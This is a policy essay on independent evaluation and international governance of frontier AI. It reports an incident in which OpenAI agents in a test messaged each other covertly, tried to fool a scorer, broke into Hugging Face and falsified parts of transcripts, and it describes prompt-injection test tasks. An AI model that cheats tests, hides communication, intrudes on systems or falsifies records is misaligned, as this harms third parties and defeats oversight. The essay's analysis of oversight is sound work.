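### The break-in at Hugging Face

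METR's investigation of a break-in shows what outside evaluators can find and how much they depend on the company for access. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to study the agents' behaviour, giving them access that no government institute could have demanded. The three started work at OpenAI's offices on 29 July, about two weeks after the attack, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August.

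OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which each agent must get its flag by exploiting a particular software flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. But it had mistakenly made some of the tasks impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. They began leaving each other messages there by creating folders.

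Roughly 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags. However, they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had.

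According to The Decoder, OpenAI had originally reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, so the outsiders changed the public account of the motive. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. This is a problem for any tester who, like AISI, relies on transcripts to catch cheating.

OpenAI set the dates the team could examine, and a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems was out of scope. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI then invited the team back twice and supplied more data, bringing the total for all three visits to six days.

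METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The team needed them because it couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts it had. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one.

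Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. This is the most important limitation, and they deserve credit for admitting it. They stand by their conclusions, but another evaluator might feel the same pressure and not mention it. A public tester such as AISI would feel it too, unless the law gave it a right of access to developers.

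### When employees talk to evaluators

Evaluators inside a company need its employees to tell them where to look. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

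OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

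*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI was looking for the source of a news story about the design of its Astra model. Balesni says the company's investigators suspected Greenblatt, who denies leaking anything. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages on the app Signal as a reason for firing them. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

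Wang was told instead that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the reason for Wang's dismissal unclear.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping the design of its models secret, and Anthropic's agreement with METR protects the same kind of information. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they can discourage employees from talking to evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. The three asked OpenAI to explain clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organizations, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety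 Researchers*.

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. It doesn't give the same explicit protection to employees who talk to a nonprofit evaluator, so they would be safer talking to a government institute.

### Verifiers paid by the companies they check

A legal duty to hire a verifier, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would stop a developer from avoiding scrutiny by declining outside evaluation. But if the developer chooses and pays the verifier, verifiers may compete for business by being lenient, as Bullock warned about Anthropic's draft bill.

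Esther Duflo and three other economists studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

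Keeping AI verifiers honest in this way would be harder. A second team can repeat a measurement at the same chimney, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are good enough, which makes a lenient verdict easier to defend.

METR avoids the problem by refusing payment for its assessments. It can afford to because donors committed around $71 million in six months, about seven times the American centre's annual budget. However, a system that covers every developer can't rely on donors.

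Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its project looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is somewhat reassuring, but the prospect of such a sale could tempt other evaluators to please a developer.

### A standards body for the industry

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a single body to test all frontier models. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers. Hassabis stepped down from leading Google's AI work in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

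AI companies would provide most of the money for the proposed US standards body, so that it could afford first-rate staff and enough computing power. At first, the companies would voluntarily share models with it for up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body would update its tests quarterly at first and eventually write secret ones. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, according to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*.

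Independent experts would hold most of the board's seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Amodei liked the direction but wanted a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models.

The law gives FINRA real authority. Firms that trade securities for the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body like FINRA, and Bloomberg reported that the SEC would also oversee the AI version. A financial regulator would be an unusual choice to supervise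 tests involving biological weapons, but any other agency would probably need a new law to take on the role.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 "without government oversight". They still modelled it on FINRA, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

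Without legal backing, this body could test its members, but a developer that disliked the rules could stay out. In the race model, a minimum safety standard that binds only cautious developers can leave everyone worse off than having no minimum standard.

President Trump's voluntary pact covers more companies. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

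- technical controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Another company could presumably hire one auditor for a narrower job and make the same claim.

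The White House has since added deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, it said the companies had promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The deadlines make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing, but each company will still write its own standards.

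### Private testers under public supervision

A government institute could supervise private evaluators and leave most routine testing to them. It would license the evaluators, assign them to developers and pay them from a fee on the industry, which would remove the incentive to please a client. It would also repeat a random sample of their evaluations. Congress did part of this for company accounts in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, when it created a board to inspect auditing firms. But companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

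Random checks would suit a small institute. In the earlier example, a team of ten could complete seven evaluations a year but none before a model's release. If private evaluators tested all 20 models before release, the team could afterwards repeat seven of the evaluations, chosen at random. An evaluator that carelessly passed three models would have about a 75% chance of having at least one rechecked. The threat of losing its licence would be serious, provided the recheck was good enough to expose the mistake.

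The institute would still have to do some work itself. A nonprofit can't easily run tests that depend on classified knowledge of nuclear weapons, and private evaluators are targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Private evaluators also can't compel a company to do anything, so METR could only describe what it had found. In the same week that OpenAI announced its four agreements, California's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and what he described as dozens of similar incidents.

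Licensing evaluators would also give politicians a new way to interfere. An administration that disliked METR's findings could threaten its licence. Evaluators would therefore need published standards and a right of appeal to an outside body, as developers would under a licensing law.

A shortage of good evaluators would be harder to fix. If only three or four organizations can test a frontier model properly, suspending one would delay releases across the industry, and officials might overlook poor work to avoid that. Random checks after release would also come too late for open-weight models, so the institute would have to test the most capable ones itself before release.

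## National institutes and companies abroad

An American law could reach almost every leading AI developer outside China, because almost all of them are American. Most AI safety institutes are in countries without one. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without permission, Business Standard reported. Australia has an AI safety institute, but it has no power to compel OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, to do anything.

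A government can have legal reach over a foreign company that wants to sell in its market. The EU's powers over American developers work this way. A company can escape by leaving the market, so the government's reach depends heavily on the market's size.

In an invented example, a developer makes $100 million a year in profit in Britain and $900 million in the EU, and a strict testing rule would cost it $200 million a year, mostly through later launches. If only Britain has the rule, the developer is better off leaving Britain. If Britain and the EU accept the same test, it stays in both and makes $800 million. If each requires its own test, at $200 million each, it complies in the EU and leaves Britain. Smaller countries therefore gain a lot from agreeing on tests. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) warned that proving a product safe by ten measures in ten jurisdictions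 would often be prohibitively expensive.

Legal reach also protects a country less than it seems to. If Britain kept a dangerous model off its market, someone abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital. The ban would help only if the developer then decided to fix the model for everyone.

An institute has *practical leverage* if companies or other governments want what it offers, such as expertise, computing power or useful findings. In 2024 some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with AISI because it did the best work, though this evidence is anecdotal. This leverage was not enough to prevail against the White House in September 2026, when AISI temporarily lost early access to new American models.

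A country without power over a foreign company is left with diplomatic influence, above all over the government that does have that power. In *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, Manthorpe calls Britain the leading "middle power" for AI. He reports that the US government's decision to cut off access to Fable caused a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their own governments to act.

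### The international network

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the institutes' network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its founding document, the Seoul Statement, called for "complementarity and interoperability", which roughly means sharing out the work and making results comparable. According to CSIS, the statement set no specific goals and only listed things the members "may" do together, such as sharing information and evaluations. Germany and Italy signed the statement but were not among the first ten members, which were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

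The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's *Mission Statement* gives their aim as "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance". The network took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The next guidance will focus on agents.

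The first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is still its best evidence on whether institutes agree. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics problems and a set of reading questions, some of which had no answer in the text. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results.

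| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (score out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores at first differed by more than five points. The three teams shared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answer in different ways. Once they fixed this, the scores almost matched.

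The gap in reading scores was harder to remove because nobody had made a mistake. The American testers had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the British testers gave it only basic ones. If a law had set a danger threshold at a score of 80, the model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the British or Singaporean ones. Governments that want to rely on each other's results therefore need to agree on both the questions and how hard testers should try to get the model to perform well.

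These tests were easy, and agreement on biological weapons would presumably be harder to reach. But AISI and its American counterpart later came to similar conclusions about GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, even though they used mostly different tasks.

The third joint test, in July 2025, was the largest, and every member except the United States took part. In the strand that Singapore led, two AI agents faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). In some tasks the user openly asked for help with fraud. In others the user asked for something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent passed these if it did the harmless job and ignored the hidden instruction.

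On average, one agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. An agent could also fail by doing a harmless task badly, so the low pass rates partly reflect incompetence. The Canadian team found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following any instructions in Farsi. The team expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

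The exercise also tested whether AI models could do the marking. One AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judges' weakness in these languages gives small institutes some leverage, since a company that wants to sell an agent in Kenya needs someone who can tell when it misbehaves in Kiswahili.

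But the exercise showed little about whether institutes working separately would agree, because Singapore ran the main tests in this strand and wrote the marking guide. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's part in all three joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third test, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. The records don't show whether the two countries wanted a bigger role. Adan and colleagues found no published joint test by the network after the third.

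An institute that can't run a test itself has to rely on another institute's result. This may be a sensible division of labour for Canada, but it makes Canada depend on the other institute's access and political freedom.

### Britain as honest broker

Britain wants to lead this cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI is well placed to be an "honest broker" because it has talented staff and doesn't belong to either AI superpower. Burnham made a similar pitch at the United Nations in September 2026, when he called for a "single set of global principles and standards".

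AISI's technical reputation supports the claim, but its neutrality is less obvious. The institute relies on American companies for access to unreleased models and works closely with British intelligence, so officials in Beijing may well see it as on the American side. A broker also needs something to offer both parties. AISI can offer China its methods, but probably not much about unreleased American models.

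Burnham's main diplomatic plan is the *Manchester Compact*, an agreement he hopes the G20 will reach while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The compact would rest on the four principles Burnham gave MPs in November 2026, which include human control, transparency and independent checks. 10 Downing Street describes human control as people being able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. AISI is due to publish draft technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

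Unlike the institutes' network, the G20 includes China, which is one clear advantage. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, reports that 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 contain no discussion of AI as a race or rivalry. I wouldn't make too much of this, because diplomats negotiate such documents until nobody objects, and several of the same governments were competing hard over AI at the time. The G20's 2019 AI principles were also non-binding.

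President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". A reasonable argument for this view is that global rules would mostly restrain American companies, while many of the governments writing them would have no leading developer of their own to slow down. Some of those governments might hope that the delay would help their own companies catch up, and American voters could fairly ask why they should have a say. But people in those countries bear the risk too, as the break-in at the Australian website showed on a small scale.

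In 2024, CSIS had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that the United States should help write the network's safety practices because they would mainly affect American companies.

The other members could go ahead without the United States. It boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, and the remaining leaders adopted a declaration anyway. But such a compact would be meant to restrain companies while excluding the government with the most power over them. It could still help if several large markets adopted the same tests, as in the example of Britain and the EU.

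It would also come late. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until November 2027 to act, The Straits Times reported.

### Whether restraint helps China

The most influential objection in Washington is that restraint at home lets foreign rivals, especially China, take the lead. Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top national priority, according to the Associated Press. In the race model, a purely American rule binds only the leader, which can leave everyone less safe than having no rule.

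The kind of restraint determines how much of its lead the United States would lose. If every American developer waited 30 days before releasing each model but kept working on the next one, the lead in released models would shrink by a month and then stay the same. The United States would still keep most of its lead if the best Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber ability, as AISI estimated.

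A company loses more of its lead if it has to wait before using a new model to build the next one, because the delays add up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both sides need six months for each generation of models. If the wait adds two months to each of the leader's generations, the rival catches up after three generations, or two years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since Chinese developers learn something from American releases and would learn less if those slowed down. But the objection is still fairly strong against a long wait that only American companies observe, though weak against a few weeks of testing.

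Chinese companies also face restraints of their own, though people who make this argument tend to assume they don't. Since August 2023, China has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Much of this process concerns political content, so it doesn't replace testing for biological weapons risks. Still, it means that Chinese officials are used to delaying a product until they are satisfied with it.

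### China's safety body and models nobody can recall

China's closest counterpart to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025 around the time of an AI summit in Paris. It brought together existing organizations, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, instead of building a central laboratory like AISI's. At first, it mainly represented China in international discussions of AI safety.

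None of the network's ten members is Chinese. The separation dates to the 2023 Bletchley summit, where China signed the declaration but did not attend the second day, according to Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Britain had reserved that day for a small group of countries "with shared values". By the end of the day, like-minded governments and leading companies had agreed to cooperate on testing models before release.

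The network has good reason to be careful about what it shares with China, because a detailed test for cyberattacks is partly a guide to carrying them out. The AI Security Institute reports that Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold dangerous details. That rule would let Chinese and Western testers compare, for example, how they catch a model cheating, without sharing the details of any attacks.

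Open-weight models make the lack of contact more harmful. A foreign institute can test a Chinese model like Kimi K3 once its weights are public. If the result is bad, the institute's government could forbid companies at home to host or sell the model, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded. Only a test before publication would come in time to prevent the model's spread, and a Chinese authority is the most likely body to require one.

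### Measuring before agreeing

Governments that don't trust each other can still start by agreeing on how to measure a danger. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They had no treaty to enforce and didn't agree to stop testing. Five years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They didn't ban underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on how to verify that ban.

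Shared tests for AI could help in the same way. If American and Chinese testers got the same result from the same model, their governments could at least debate how to respond rather than whether the danger was real. The first joint test suggests that this is feasible for simple tests but takes some work even among allies. A shared record of accidents would be another modest start. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body that would keep a register of serious AI security incidents and set standards for containing dangerous models, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

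AI development would be harder to monitor than nuclear testing. Instruments in another country can detect a large explosion, but not what a company is training inside a data centre. If a government promised to hold its developers back, rivals would have little reason to believe it unless it let someone check. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could work on *verification*, meaning ways to check such promises, among other subjects. This work would suit a country that has skilled testers and few leading developers of its own. Washington and Beijing would both need the results before either could safely sign a binding agreement.
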